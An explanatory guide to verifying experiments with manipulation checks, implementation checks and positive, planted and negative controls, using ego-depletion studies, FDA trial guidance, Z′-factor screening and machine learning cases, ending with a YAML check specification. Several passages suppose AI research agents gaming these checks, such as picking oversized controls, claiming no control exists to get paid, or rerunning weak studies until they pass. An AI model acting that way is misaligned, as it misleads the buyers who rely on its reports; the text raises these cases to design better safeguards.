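The confidence intervals are more informative than the minimum detectable effects because they reflect the data as well as the design. One control tested whether unnecessary warnings did harm by having agents work without any faults. Its minimum detectable effect was 17 points, but the observed difference was zero, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 5.3. If 10 points were the smallest difference that mattered, this result would pass an equivalence test. The estimate was probably this precise because only 10 of the 114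 pairs had different outcomes. The control with 50 pairs also had an observed difference of zero, but 18 of its pairs had different outcomes and its interval ran from −16 to 16, so it would fail the same test.

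## Manipulation checks, implementation checks and room for an effect to show

More data help only if the two conditions differ and the scores can show the difference. For many of the true hypotheses that VERITAS refuted, it had plenty of patients but faulty code. Researchers can check for such problems directly. A manipulation check measures whether the intervention changed what the researcher wanted it to change. An implementation check tests whether the program ran the planned experiment. Floor and ceiling checks test whether scores are too close to the minimum or maximum for a difference to appear.

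PCI Registered Reports counts manipulation checks among positive controls, but it helps to distinguish the two. A manipulation check shows that the cause changed, while a positive control shows that the experiment can detect an effect.

### The dispute over ego depletion

Psychologists often want to change a state they can't observe, such as fear or tiredness. They choose a film or a task that should produce it, then ask participants how afraid or tired they feel. If the two groups in the experiment give the same answers, researchers can learn little from a null result about what fear or tiredness does.

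Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just exerted self-control do worse on the next task that requires it. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) tested the theory in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. The effect was *d* = 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15), which is too precise an estimate for a lack of data to explain the null result.

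In *Misguided effort with elusive implications*, Baumeister and Vohs (2016) blamed the replication's null result on "manipulation failure". In the usual task, participants build a habit by crossing out every letter e on a page, then have to resist it when the rules become more complicated. The replication used a computer task in which participants pressed a button for words containing an e that was not next to another vowel. Baumeister and Vohs thought these participants had nothing to resist because they had built no habit. The participants also reported that the task was frustrating but not tiring, and Baumeister and Vohs consider fatigue the closest thing to a reliable sign of depletion.

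They may have been right about the task, but they had approved it before the study. They explained afterward that they had only meant "Sure, go ahead". The commentator in Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* doubted that they would have questioned the task if the results had been positive. In *Updating beliefs*, Inzlicht accepted the null result, though it seemed to contradict two decades of research.

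Baumeister and Vohs also cited a reanalysis in which participants in the depletion group who found the first task more taxing did worse on the second. This is weak support because participants were not randomly assigned to find the task more or less taxing. Someone who struggles with one task may struggle with the next for reasons other than depletion.

Vohs then helped lead a new test with familiar tasks, reported in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), which involved 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Twenty laboratories used the letter-crossing task, including the stage that builds a habit, and then timed how long people persisted with puzzles, most of which were unsolvable. The other sixteen had people write a story, in one condition without using the letters A and N, and then answer estimation questions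 such as how many seeds a watermelon has. After the second task, participants rated how much effort the first had taken and how tired it had made them.

This time the main manipulation check passed, with ratings of effort and difficulty 1.64 standard deviations higher in the depletion condition. The effect on self-control was still only 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Vohs and colleagues had expected about 0.30, roughly halfway between the 2016 result and an earlier meta-analysis. Of the two procedures, the writing task raised effort ratings by 3.09 standard deviations and the letter task by only 0.46, but the effect on self-control was 0.01 for the writing task and 0.12 for the letter task. If effort used up self-control, one would expect the writing task to have the larger effect, although the procedures also differed in their second tasks.

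A determined defender of the theory could still dispute this null result. Fatigue, the measure Baumeister and Vohs had preferred in 2016, rose by only 0.24 standard deviations, from 2.89 to 3.29 on a seven-point scale. If both camps had agreed beforehand that fatigue must rise by at least half a point, the 2021 study would have narrowly failed. A pass mark therefore needs a minimum size as well as a direction, and the size should be based on evidence about how large a change the theory requires.

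Passing a manipulation check also doesn't show what else the manipulation changed. *Making inferential leaps* describes the ideal manipulation as one that changes only the intended state. The 2021 tasks raised frustration by 1.14 standard deviations, far more than they raised fatigue. If self-control had suffered, frustration could have been the reason.

### Dropping the cases that fail

Researchers sometimes use checks to remove individual participants instead of judging the whole experiment. Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of their participants under rules they had fixed in advance. One rule removed 83 people who had used forbidden letters in their stories, but only the depletion group had any forbidden letters. A rule like this removes people from only one group, which undermines random assignment. The people who remain in that group may be unusually careful, and their good performance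 on the second task could hide a real effect.

In this study the exclusions seem to have mattered little. The effect in the full sample was 0.08, which was statistically significant but tiny. An AI agent could make a similar mistake by discarding the training runs in which a new method crashed and comparing the rest with all the baseline runs. It is safer to keep every case in the main comparison and use the check to judge whether the experiment as a whole can answer the question.

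### Checks that alter the effect

Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) argue in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that asking people about their feelings can change those feelings. A check can therefore erase an effect, as in a study they cite where sorrow made people less satisfied with life in general, but not if they had first described how they felt. A check can also create an effect. In other experiments, the ease of a memory task affected later judgments only when participants had rated its ease beforehand.

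A dispute about smiling shows how hard it is to assess the damage a check does. In a well-known study, people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile. A large replication added a video camera to confirm that participants held the pen correctly, and found no effect. A later experiment found the effect without the camera but not with it. But the difference between those two results was not significant, so the camera may not have suppressed the effect.

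Hauser and colleagues examined 614 papers from five psychology journals. A third used a manipulation check, and 88% of those used a verbal one that always came at the same point in the procedure. The paper suggests several remedies:

- Researchers can ask after the main outcome, as Vohs and colleagues did. The question can't then affect the outcome, but the feeling may have faded, or the second task may have changed it.
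- They can run the experiment with and without the check and compare the results. This is the only direct test of whether the check interferes, but it doubles the number of conditions.
- They can measure something participants won't notice, such as reaction times or the words they choose in an essay.
- They can test the manipulation in a separate pilot study, which Hauser and colleagues prefer.

A pilot cannot show that the manipulation also worked in the main study, so it suits a stable procedure better than one that varies between laboratories. If it is doubtful that the manipulation works, a check that might interfere with the experiment is still better than none. *The Key Role of Manipulation Checks for Validity Control* defends manipulation checks as a test of the premises on which the experiment rests.

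The same problem arises in experiments on language models. If a researcher asks a model in the middle of a conversation whether it noticed the worked example, the question becomes part of the text the model responds to. The researcher can avoid this by asking the question in a copy of the conversation and then discarding the copy.

### Did the change reach the program?

Researchers can check much of a machine learning experiment without questioning anyone. They can read the settings from the running program, usually in the first minute and without affecting the result. But people often check the configuration file instead and assume that the program used those settings.

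The nanoGPT speedrun shows how long such an assumption can last. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Every record came with its code, so any contributor could inspect it. Yet for months nobody noticed that the compiled code was silently ignoring a parameter called window_size.

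This parameter limits how many earlier words each word in a text can draw on. If contributors had changed it to test a shorter or longer window, they would have compared two identical programs and might have concluded that window size makes no difference. METR does not report whether anyone drew that conclusion.

Station, a system in which several AI agents explore ideas and develop methods in a shared environment, found the bug. *The Station* (2025) describes the system as autonomous, but METR notes that the resulting record also credits a human and that nobody outside the team knows how much direction the agents received.

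METR doesn't explain how the bug arose, but compilation, which translates code into a faster program before it runs, makes such mistakes easy. McCormick (2026), describing similar training code, explains that it runs fastest when sizes are fixed during compilation. If the compiler also fixes a setting, the program can keep using the old value after someone changes it.

A second case shows why the check has to be specific. *4k spike investigation*, from the documentation of the model-training software Forgather, describes training runs that were supposed to use texts of 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). The program accepted the setting but never passed it to the component that prepared the texts, which cut them at 4,096 tokens. Another component then filled the remaining space with padding. The command line showed the right length, and the padding made the data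 the right size. Only a count of the tokens that weren't padding would have exposed the fault at the start. The developers found it later because the trained models made unusually large errors every 4,096 tokens.

A good implementation check therefore measures a consequence of the setting as close as possible to where the setting takes effect. For a window size, the researcher can change one word that lies outside the window and see whether the output changes. In a single layer, it shouldn't. If it does, the program is using a larger window than the plan requires. (Across many layers, information can travel further than one window, so the researcher should test one layer alone.)

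### Differences between the two systems

The next step is to check that the treated and untreated systems differ where the intervention acts and nowhere else. In the worked-example study, the two sets of prompts should be identical apart from the example. If the new prompts also include an instruction to give shorter answers, because someone edited the wrong template, the experiment tests two changes at once, and their effects may cancel out.

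This comparison has to use a quantity that the intervention changes even if the hypothesis is false, such as the text of the prompts. Final scores are a poor choice because reruns with the same seed still vary slightly. An ignored setting can therefore produce two different scores, which look like evidence that the setting had some effect. Requiring the scores to differ by more than this noise would be worse, because the check would then fail correct null results.

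### Reproducing the baseline

An untreated system often has a published score, so researchers can easily test the data, training code and scoring program together by trying to reproduce it. *Negative Results & Insights* (2026), a report on techniques that failed in a contest for small language models, begins with this test. Its starting system had a published score of 1.1250 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, and the rerun scored 1.1257. The contest's simplest recipe scored 1.2244, so the rerun recovered more than 99% of the published improvement over it. The failures reported afterward are more credible because the same setup had reproduced a known result.

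How closely a baseline should match its published score depends on the noise between seeds and the size of the effect the researcher is looking for. A tolerance smaller than the noise would fail sound experiments. But if the baseline misses its published score by ten times the smallest effect of interest, the setup probably differs in some important way, and the researcher should find the difference before testing anything new. A weak baseline can also create false successes, because a new technique may appear to help only by fixing what was wrong with the baseline.

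However, reproducing the baseline does not test the treated system. In the window-size case, the untreated program and every "treated" one would have reproduced the baseline record perfectly.

### Baselines of 2% and 98%

Even if the code works and the worked example helps, very easy or very hard problems can hide the effect. At a baseline of 98%, accuracy can rise by at most 2 points, so a 10-point improvement is impossible whatever the sample size.

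It would be fairer to expect a smaller gain near the ends of the scale. One way to model this is with odds, the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The original improvement from 60% to 70% multiplies the odds by 1.56. If the worked example has the same effect on the odds at every level of difficulty, the results are:

| Accuracy without the example | Accuracy with it | Power with 500 problems per condition | Problems per condition for 90% power |
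|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% | 19% | about 4,500 |
| 60% | 70% | 91% | about 470 |
| 98% | 98.7% | 14% | about 6,800 |

More problems would help in this model, but it would take ten to fifteen times as many. In practice, adding problems may not help at all. If the model being tested scores 98% and misses the other 2% only because the answer key contains mistakes, no improvement in the model can raise its score. Scores at the floor can be just as hard to move if the problems require knowledge that the model lacks and a worked example can't supply.

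The same calculation shows that, with 500 problems per condition, power stays above 80% as long as the baseline is between about 17% and 76%. The upper limit of the acceptable range in the earlier plan, 40% to 80%, was slightly too high, since power at a baseline of 80% is only 74%.

The researcher can then pilot the old instructions on problems that will not appear in the main study. On 100 problems, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is well within the range. If the score is 75%, the true figure could easily be above 80%, so the researcher would add harder problems and repeat the pilot. The researcher would fix the problem set and the range before testing the new instructions.

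Even when the model's average score is in the right range, an effect may have little room to show, because each problem may be either trivial or impossible for the model. The pilot can check for this by giving the model each problem ten times, with some randomness in its answers. If the model solves nearly every problem either all ten times or never, the set needs more problems of medium difficulty. This pattern is only a warning sign, because a good intervention might help the model solve problems it never solved before.

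Ceilings also occur in measures of time. In the puzzle task of Vohs and colleagues, the experimenter stopped people after 1,200 seconds. Those in the easier condition persisted for 1,012 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 266, so the limit was 0.7 standard deviations above the average. Many participants probably reached it. The depletion group persisted for 27 seconds less on average, and the gap might have been larger without the limit. The laboratories had judged in advance whether the task would produce enough variation, but they could have measured the variation in a pilot.

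### Three checks for a new regularizer

Overfitting occurs when a model learns its training examples so closely that it does much worse on new ones. A regularizer is a change to training that discourages this. Suppose an agent is testing whether a new regularizer reduces overfitting in a neural network that sorts images into ten classes. The regularizer adds a penalty for large activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next.

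The outcome is the gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on test images. Without the regularizer, the published figures are 97% and 72%, a gap of 25 points. The buyer cares about a reduction of at least 2 points. If the gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, ten runs with the regularizer and ten without give more than 95% power. The agent registers these checks before the main runs:

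| Check | When | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | End of training, on separate validation images | Average activation at least 20% smaller than in the untreated run with the same seed, for at least 9 of the 10 seeds |
| Implementation: the penalty is active | First training step, same seed and images in both conditions | Training loss higher than in the untreated run by the expected penalty, to within 1% |
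| Implementation: the baseline reproduces | After the ten untreated runs | Average test accuracy between 71% and 73% |
| Room for an effect | Pilot of three untreated runs | Gap of 10 to 50 points |

The 20% figure is a judgment, and the agent should justify it, for instance from the activations of models known to overfit less. The range for the baseline is based on the noise between seeds. If test accuracy varies between seeds by half a point, the average of ten runs will almost never be off by a full point by chance. The minimum gap of 10 points is five times the smallest reduction of interest. With a gap of 1.5 points, the regularizer could not achieve a 2-point reduction even if it eliminated overfitting. If the gap is too small, the agent could train on fewer images, which usually widens it, and repeat the pilot. The upper limit on the gap guards against a model that has learned almost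 nothing it can apply to new images.

The manipulation and implementation checks are more useful together. A programmer can add the penalty to the reported loss but leave it out of the calculation that updates the network. The first-step check would pass, but the activations would not shrink. If the code is correct and the activations still don't shrink, the penalty is probably too weak. Neither failure would be evidence against the regularizer.

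Suppose every check passes and the regularizer reduces the gap by 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −0.7 to 0.9. The interval excludes a 2-point change in either direction, so the agent can report that this regularizer, at this strength and on these images, has no effect large enough to matter. The agent can't extend that claim to smaller activations in general, because a network can shrink the activations in one layer and enlarge the weights in the next without changing its predictions.

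Some bugs would escape all of these checks. Suppose the script that calculates the final gap loads models from an old, untreated experiment instead of the regularized ones. The penalty was active, the activations shrank, the baseline was right and there was plenty of overfitting to reduce, but the script never scored a treated model. To catch this bug, the agent would have to use the same script to score models trained with a regularizer known to work, and see whether the gap falls.

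## Positive controls and planted effects

Scoring a regularizer known to work would expose the faulty script. A known effect shows up in the results only if the intervention, training, measurement and statistical test all work, so a positive control can reveal faults that nobody thought to check for.

Suppose again that three in ten experiments contain a silent fault that removes every effect. A working version of the worked-example study almost always detects the 15-point improvement from its control instructions, while a broken one shows a significant improvement by chance about 2.5% of the time. Among experiments that pass this positive control, about 1% have the fault, down from 30%.

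This assumes that any fault in the main comparison would also affect the control. If only half of the faults affect the control, 18% of the experiments that pass are still broken. A researcher who runs the control through an older, well-tested script learns little about the new script that runs the main comparison. The control should use the same code, settings and analysis as the main experiment and differ only in the intervention.

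### Assay sensitivity in clinical trials

A positive control demonstrates what drug regulators call assay sensitivity. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of an international guideline, defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

In most trials, the sponsor hopes to show that a new drug beats a placebo. Careless work makes a difference harder to find, so the sponsor has a strong reason to avoid it. A non-inferiority trial instead aims to show that the new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Carelessness can help the sponsor of such a trial, and the FDA warns of a "much weaker stimulus" to prevent problems that hide differences. A good drug and a bad one look more alike when patients skip their pills, take other medicines, recover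 on their own or don't have the disease.

Suppose the old drug cures 70% of patients, a placebo would cure 50%, and the new drug does nothing. With 400 patients per group and a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points, a well-run trial would almost never find the new drug non-inferior. But if patients in both groups stop taking their pills, both cure rates would be 50%, and the trial would find the useless drug non-inferior about 81% of the time. A placebo group would expose the problem, because the old drug would do no better than the placebo and the trial evidently couldn't detect an effective drug.

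Sloppy measurement adds noise, which widens the confidence interval and makes non-inferiority harder to show. This gives the sponsor a reason to reduce noise, but less reason to prevent errors that shrink the difference between treatments. An equivalence test gives a research agent the same mixed incentive. Small samples make the test harder to pass, but a script that drops the worked example makes the two conditions identical. With 500 problems per condition and equivalence bounds of 10 percentage points either way, that broken experiment would pass about 89% of the time.

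Where a placebo would put patients at risk of serious harm, the FDA accepts indirect evidence of assay sensitivity. Similar past trials must have regularly detected effective drugs, and the new trial must match them in design and quality. This works for many infections, where treated patients recover far more often than untreated ones. It doesn't work well for depression, anxiety or seasonal allergies, because effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials.

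For the same reason, a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a certain side effect should usually include another drug that does cause it.

### The Z′-factor in drug screening

Laboratories that search for new drugs test large libraries of compounds automatically, often giving each compound a single small well on a plastic plate. Some wells hold a compound known to work (the positive control) and others hold none (the negative control). The Z′-factor measures how clearly the two kinds of well differ:

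Z′ = 1 − 3 × (sdₚ + sdₙ) / |meanₚ − meanₙ|

where sd is the standard deviation, p stands for the positive control and n for the negative.

Suppose the wells glow when an enzyme is active, and the laboratory wants a compound that blocks the enzyme. Untreated wells have an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 8, while wells with a known inhibitor average 20 with a standard deviation of 4. Then Z′ = 1 − 3 × 12 / 80 = 0.55. Three standard deviations below the untreated average is 76, and three above the inhibited average is 32. The gap between those limits is 44, or 55% of the distance between the averages. If the standard deviation of the untreated wells rose to 12, Z′ would fall to 0.40.

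*A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation of high throughput screening assays* (Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg, 1999) introduced Z′ because laboratories had no well-defined criteria for judging an assay or comparing it with others. ICCB-Longwood, a screening facility at Harvard, treats a Z′ of 0.5 as the absolute minimum for high-throughput work. At that value, the averages of the positive and negative controls are 12 standard deviations apart if both controls are equally noisy. The standard has to be far higher than in psychology because researchers must often decide from a single well whether to investigate a compound further.

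The Z′ threshold of 0.5 is still a convention. According to ICCB-Longwood's *Data Analysis/Informatics* page, screens that silence genes by RNA interference often stay below 0.5 even under the best conditions, but have been productive anyway. The facility also observes that real screens rarely reach the quality of pilot runs, which is a good reason to run controls alongside the main experiment. *A Novel High-Throughput Screening Platform Identifies Itaconate Derivatives from Marine Penicillium antarcticum* describes a laboratory that required a Z′ of 0.5 at each step of development and then recalculated it on every plate.

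A laboratory can also weaken a control by replacing it. *High TNF and NF-κB Pathway Dependency Are Associated with AZD5582 Sensitivity*, a cancer study, used two drugs as positive controls and required a Z′ above 0.3 on each plate. When a cancer cell line responded to neither drug, the researchers calculated Z′ from blank wells instead. Blank wells show that the instrument can tell cells from no cells, but not that it could have detected a drug acting on those particular cells.

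### Matching the control to the target

A high Z′ means the assay can find compounds as strong as the positive control, but it may still miss weaker ones. In the enzyme example, a compound one-tenth as strong as the known inhibitor would lower the brightness from 100 to 92. If the laboratory follows up only wells below 76, it will detect that compound about 2% of the time, despite the Z′ of 0.55.

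The same thing happens in a comparison of two groups. With 50 observations per group, an experiment detects a control effect of *d* = 1.5 almost every time but a target effect of *d* = 0.3 only about 32% of the time. The control passes, but a null result on the target is still easy to get. An agent that can choose its own control and only has to pass it would do best to pick the largest effect it can find.

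Large controls can also hide partial faults. Suppose a bug applies the intervention to only part of the data and halves every effect. The control effect shrinks from 1.5 to 0.75, which the experiment still detects 96% of the time. The target effect shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15, and the power to detect it falls from 32% to about 12%.

Ideally, the control's effect should be the same size as the smallest effect of interest, and the experiment should test it with the same sample size as the main test. For a *d* of 0.3 and 90% power, that means about 235 observations per group. Such a control tests the sample size and the implementation together. It requires only 50% more data, because the control and the main test can share one untreated group.

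If the only available control effect is larger than the target effect, the researcher can compare the measured control effect with its known size. If a bug halved the 15-point control effect in the worked-example study to 7.5 points, the improvement would still be significant about 70% of the time with 500 problems per condition. If the plan also required the 95% confidence interval to include 15 points, the faulty experiment would pass only about 30% of the time, but a sound experiment would fail about one time in twenty.

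### Known effects, planted effects and blind injections

A positive control taken from the literature tests the whole experiment, including the intervention. But the published effect size may be inflated, and an effect found with one model or population may not exist in another. If such a control fails, the experiment may be broken or the literature may be wrong.

A planted effect avoids this uncertainty because the researcher creates the effect. In the worked-example study, the researcher could pick a random quarter of the problems and put the correct answer where the worked example normally goes. If the model copies the answers, its accuracy on those problems rises from 60% to nearly 100%, and its overall accuracy rises by about 10 points, which is the target. If the script drops the worked examples, it would drop the answers too, and the increase would not appear.

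Where a planted effect is introduced determines what it tests. Changing some wrong answers to right ones in the results file would test only the statistical analysis. Planting answers in the prompt would test more, but it would raise the score even on problems far too hard for the model, so it can't show whether better instructions could have helped. A published control that works by improving the model's reasoning could show that, so it is worth running alongside the planted answers if the budget allows.

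Planted effects also let researchers check whether an experiment measures the size of an effect correctly. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studies the tests that automated discovery systems use to accept their own findings. It describes a program that looks for missing quantities in physical processes. The experimenters hid a product carrying 1.200 units of charge per event, and the program estimated 1.192. But to avoid mistaking poor calibration for a discovery, the program ignores any imbalance below 6% of the incoming charge. When the hidden product carried only 2.5% or 5% of that charge, the program reported nothing, although the imbalances were 16 and 31 standard errors from zero. A researcher who had planted only the larger charge would not have known that the program misses these smaller ones.

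Analysts may also work harder on a case they know is a test. A blind injection prevents this by hiding the planted effect among the real data. The best-known example comes from LIGO, the American observatory for gravitational waves. In September 2010 its detectors, together with the European detector Virgo, picked up what looked like a signal from two very dense objects merging. A small team had permission to fake such signals by moving the detectors' mirrors, and the other scientists knew this might happen but not when. They analyzed the signal for about six months and drafted a paper. In March 2011 their colleagues opened a sealed envelope and revealed that the signal was an injection.

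The exercise tested the scientists' judgment as well as the instruments and software. An AI agent could face the same test if it can't tell planted cases from real ones. That depends partly on who has the list of planted cases.

### How many controls are enough

LIGO's exercise was a single success, which says little about how often the scientists would miss a signal. If an experiment misses a planted effect with probability *m*, it detects *n* independent ones in a row with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the record doesn't rule out with 95% confidence:

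upper bound on the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the planted effects are as large as the target, the bound also sets a minimum for the Bayes factor of a null result, (1 − alpha) / beta:

| Detections in a row, no misses | Miss rate is below | Bayes factor for a null is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 12 | 22% | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14% | 6.8 |
| 59 | 5% | 19 |

A sound experiment with 90% power detects all 20 of 20 planted effects only 12% of the time, so a plan shouldn't require it to detect every one. It typically detects 18, which puts an upper bound of about 28% on the miss rate.

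Testing a program that scores text on 59 planted cases takes little time or compute. If each case requires training a model, few researchers can run that many. They may have to use one or two controls to show that a known effect reaches the final result, and rely on a power calculation to estimate the experiment's sensitivity.

In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) used planted cases to test a scorer. The study compares ways of having AI systems review computer code, and the scorer, a language model, judged whether each problem they reported was real. For one version of the reviewing system, the scorer rejected none of the 178 reports, so either the reviewer was very accurate or the scorer accepted nearly everything.

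Kwon mixed 206 invented reports, designed to span three levels of difficulty, into the scorer's input, and the scorer rejected them all. But the reports were easy to spot, since some referred to parts of the code that did not exist. Kwon concluded that planted cases calibrate a scorer only for cases no harder than they are.

So Kwon preregistered a harder test. It used 12 reports that the scorer had accepted, each with a detail changed to make it false, such as the fault's location or a number. The scorer rejected all 12, though Kwon had predicted that it would catch only 40% to 75% of them. It accepted 11 of 12 unaltered reports and abstained on the other.

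The scorer rejected all twelve altered reports, which puts an upper bound of 22% on its miss rate (Kwon uses a rougher approximation and gives 25%). But six of those reports claimed that the code was correct, so the scorer could have rejected them for not describing a fault, without checking the code. With only the other six, the upper bound is 39%. The unaltered reports are weaker evidence than they look, because the scorer seems to have accepted them once already.

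Kwon also had to build the test set twice. In the first version, the labels and the alternating order revealed which reports were false, so a perfect score might have come from reading the labels. Kwon noticed this before scoring, replaced the labels with neutral ones, and shuffled the order.

The bounds also hold only if the planted cases are independent. In the main part of Kwon's study, four reviewing systems each examined eight pieces of code with planted defects three times. In 21 of the 32 combinations of system and code, the system either found the defect all three times or never found it, so repeating a case adds little information. If a system found the defect in all 24 runs, the formula would bound its miss rate at 12%, but with only eight independent cases the bound would be 31%.

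### When a control fails

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also shows how much a test's sensitivity can vary between settings. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to split a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and they name each feature after the words that accompany it. To test whether these names describe what the features do, the experimenters removed one feature at a time and checked whether this hurt the model's prediction of the word in the feature's name more than its prediction of other words. It did for 45% of 405 features, but for only 0.5% of similarly active features with other names.

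The remaining 55% could mean that many names are wrong, or that the test misses real effects. As a positive control, the experimenters removed directions in the model's activity that, by calculation, should strongly affect the prediction of the word. They did this in two layers of each of two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M:

| Model and layer | Test detected the control | Control had the wrong sign |
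|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% |

In layer 8 of the larger model, removing the direction nearly always harmed other predictions more than the one it should have harmed. Because the control failed there, its 7% detection rate doesn't show whether the test could have detected a real effect. The experimenters therefore relied on the control only in the smaller model, where the test detected 90% of the controls and supported 40% of the named features. They used the same score to decide which controls were valid and whether the test had detected them, which is a weakness of this choice.

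Even the 90% may overstate the removal test's sensitivity to a typical feature. The control directions were chosen by calculating what affects the word most, so their effects are probably larger. A second test also suggests that the removal test misses real effects. It activated each feature where it was normally inactive, and supported 100 of the 222 features that the removal test had not. A researcher who accepted the removal test's null results would have dismissed those 100 features too soon.

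The same paper gives an example of what to do after a failure. The experimenters audited SHAPE, a published method for tracking how a language model's interpretation of a problem changes as it reasons. They compared genuine reasoning with scrambled versions and found little difference, which they could easily have published as evidence that the method doesn't work. But they had also joined two separate solutions to the same problem, creating an obvious restart that the method should notice, and it failed to distinguish these from genuine reasoning too. They attributed this failure to their use of a smaller language model than the original, which didn't fit on their hardware, and called the audit inconclusive.

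Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it*, was similarly careful in interpreting a null result. The randomized study had two language models turn psychological theories into small programs, and tested whether explicit instructions made the programs more alike than ordinary prose did. When the programs were compared by changing one input at a time, the result was a clear null. Panossian ruled out two technical explanations but did not claim that the study could have detected an effect, because "no positive control was registered and none was run".

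A planted effect would have been easy to add here because it needed no new calls to the language models. Panossian could have replaced some of one model's programs with slightly altered copies of the other's, making the programs in one condition more alike by a known amount, and then run the usual analysis. This would also have tested the very strict decision rule, which required 27 criteria to pass under each of two methods of analysis before a result counted as support. Nobody knows how often a real effect of a useful size would pass all of them.

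When the study's programs faced changes to two inputs at once, one measure of similarity did improve, by 0.52 under the first method but by only 0.07 under the second. The required minimum was 0.15. Panossian could not tell whether the first method had exaggerated a small effect or the second had compressed a large one. Analyzing a planted effect of known size with both methods would also have helped to show which had happened.

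### Negative controls

Panossian did run negative controls, such as repeating the analysis on deliberately mismatched data. These controls protect against false successes, but they can't support a null result, because an analysis that never finds anything passes all of them.

Positive controls have the opposite weakness, because an analysis that always finds an effect will detect every planted one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an example. Scientists often try to describe a complicated system with fewer variables, and one standard test is whether the new variables can predict their own future. The experimenters tried a description that replaces every state with zero. Zero predicts zero perfectly, so this empty description passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of numerical errors.

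The experimenters then added a second test, which required the description to preserve certain measurable quantities. The empty description failed it on all 129 systems. They also tried both tests together on systems they had built themselves. All 24 correct descriptions passed both tests and none of the 72 empty ones did, although 47 of the 72 had passed the original test alone. The correct descriptions were needed because a test that rejected everything would also reject all the empty ones.

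Negative controls can be too easy, just as positive ones can. The experimenters checked whether the procedure for naming features would also name meaningless ones, and it rejected all 16 they tried. But a feature needed a score above 4 to get a name, and the meaningless ones scored at most 1.2. The real features on which some of them were modelled scored well over 100. The experimenters acknowledge that this check tested little. A better negative control would score just below the threshold.

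In the worked-example study, the simplest negative control compares the old instructions with themselves on two sets of problems. About 5% of such comparisons should be significant. Chance alone would produce 5 or more significant results out of 20 only about 0.3% of the time, so a researcher who got that many should look for an error in the analysis, such as counting repeated answers to one problem as independent.

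A negative control can also explain a null result. Suppose the researcher replaces the worked example with irrelevant text of the same length, expecting no effect, and accuracy falls 5 points below its level with the short instructions alone. Longer prompts apparently distract this model. A worked example that improves its reasoning by 5 points would then show no gain over the short instructions, even though it beats the irrelevant text by 5 points.

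### When no effect is known

A new method or question may have no published effect to use as a positive control. In computer experiments, researchers can usually plant one. They can also try an extreme dose of the intervention. An agent testing the new regularizer could multiply the penalty by a thousand, which should cripple the network and nearly close the gap between training and test accuracy. This would happen whether or not the normal penalty helps, so the check is outcome-neutral. The check would also expose a script that loads the wrong models, because the gap would then stay the same.

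Such an extreme dose shows only that the parts of the experiment are connected. The agent can learn more by lowering the dose in steps until the experiment no longer detects its effect. If the experiment can still detect a dose that closes the gap by 2 points, that dose is a control of the right size, even without outside evidence about how large the effect should be.

Sometimes neither approach is possible. The FDA advises that when an established drug has more than occasionally failed to beat a placebo in similar trials, and nothing about those trials explains the failures, only a finding that the new drug is superior can be interpreted. A researcher without a usable control can adopt the same rule by stating in the plan that a significant effect will count as evidence and a null as inconclusive. An agent paid in full for an inconclusive result could misuse this rule by claiming that no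 control exists, so the buyer should ask it to explain why it could not plant an effect.

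## Writing the criteria for an automated pipeline and tying them to reward

A journal reviewer can read a plan in ordinary prose and ask the authors what they meant. If a program pays research agents automatically, each check must be in a form the program can evaluate, stating what to measure, when to measure it, what result passes and what to do on failure. The buyer can then tie the reward to the checks, but has to account for agents that rerun a weak study until it passes.

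### The worked-example study as a specification

The plan for the worked-example study fits in a short text file:

```yaml
hypothesis: a worked example in the instructions raises accuracy
outcome: accuracy(new) - accuracy(old), in percentage points
sesoi: 10            # the buyer sets this
sample: 500 problems per condition
attempts: 2

checks:
  room_for_effect:
    when: pilot, before the main run
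    metric: accuracy(old) on 200 separate problems
    pass: 40% to 70%
    on_fail: change the problem set, repeat the pilot
  example_present:
    when: after 20 prompts, and again at the end
    metric: which prompts contain the example
    pass: all new prompts, no old ones
    on_fail: repair, start again on fresh problems
  sample_complete:
    when: end of the main run
    metric: scored answers per condition
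    pass: 500
    on_fail: INVALID
  positive_control:
    when: end of the main run, before computing the outcome
    metric: accuracy(control) - accuracy(old)
    pass: at least 9 points
    on_fail: repair, start again on fresh problems

verdict:             # the first line that applies
  INVALID: a check failed and no attempt remains
  SUPPORTED: the 95% interval lies above 0
  INFORMATIVE_NULL: the 90% interval lies below the SESOI
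  INCONCLUSIVE: anything else
```

The positive control is the 15-point one from the earlier plan. With a pass mark of 9 points, a sound experiment passes about 98% of the time. A bug that halves every effect lowers the pass rate to 31%, and one that removes every effect lowers it to 0.2%. The control shares its old-instruction problems with the main comparison, so studies in which the old instructions happened to score low are slightly more likely to pass. Because nearly every sound study passes, this shifts the main result by less than 0.1 points.

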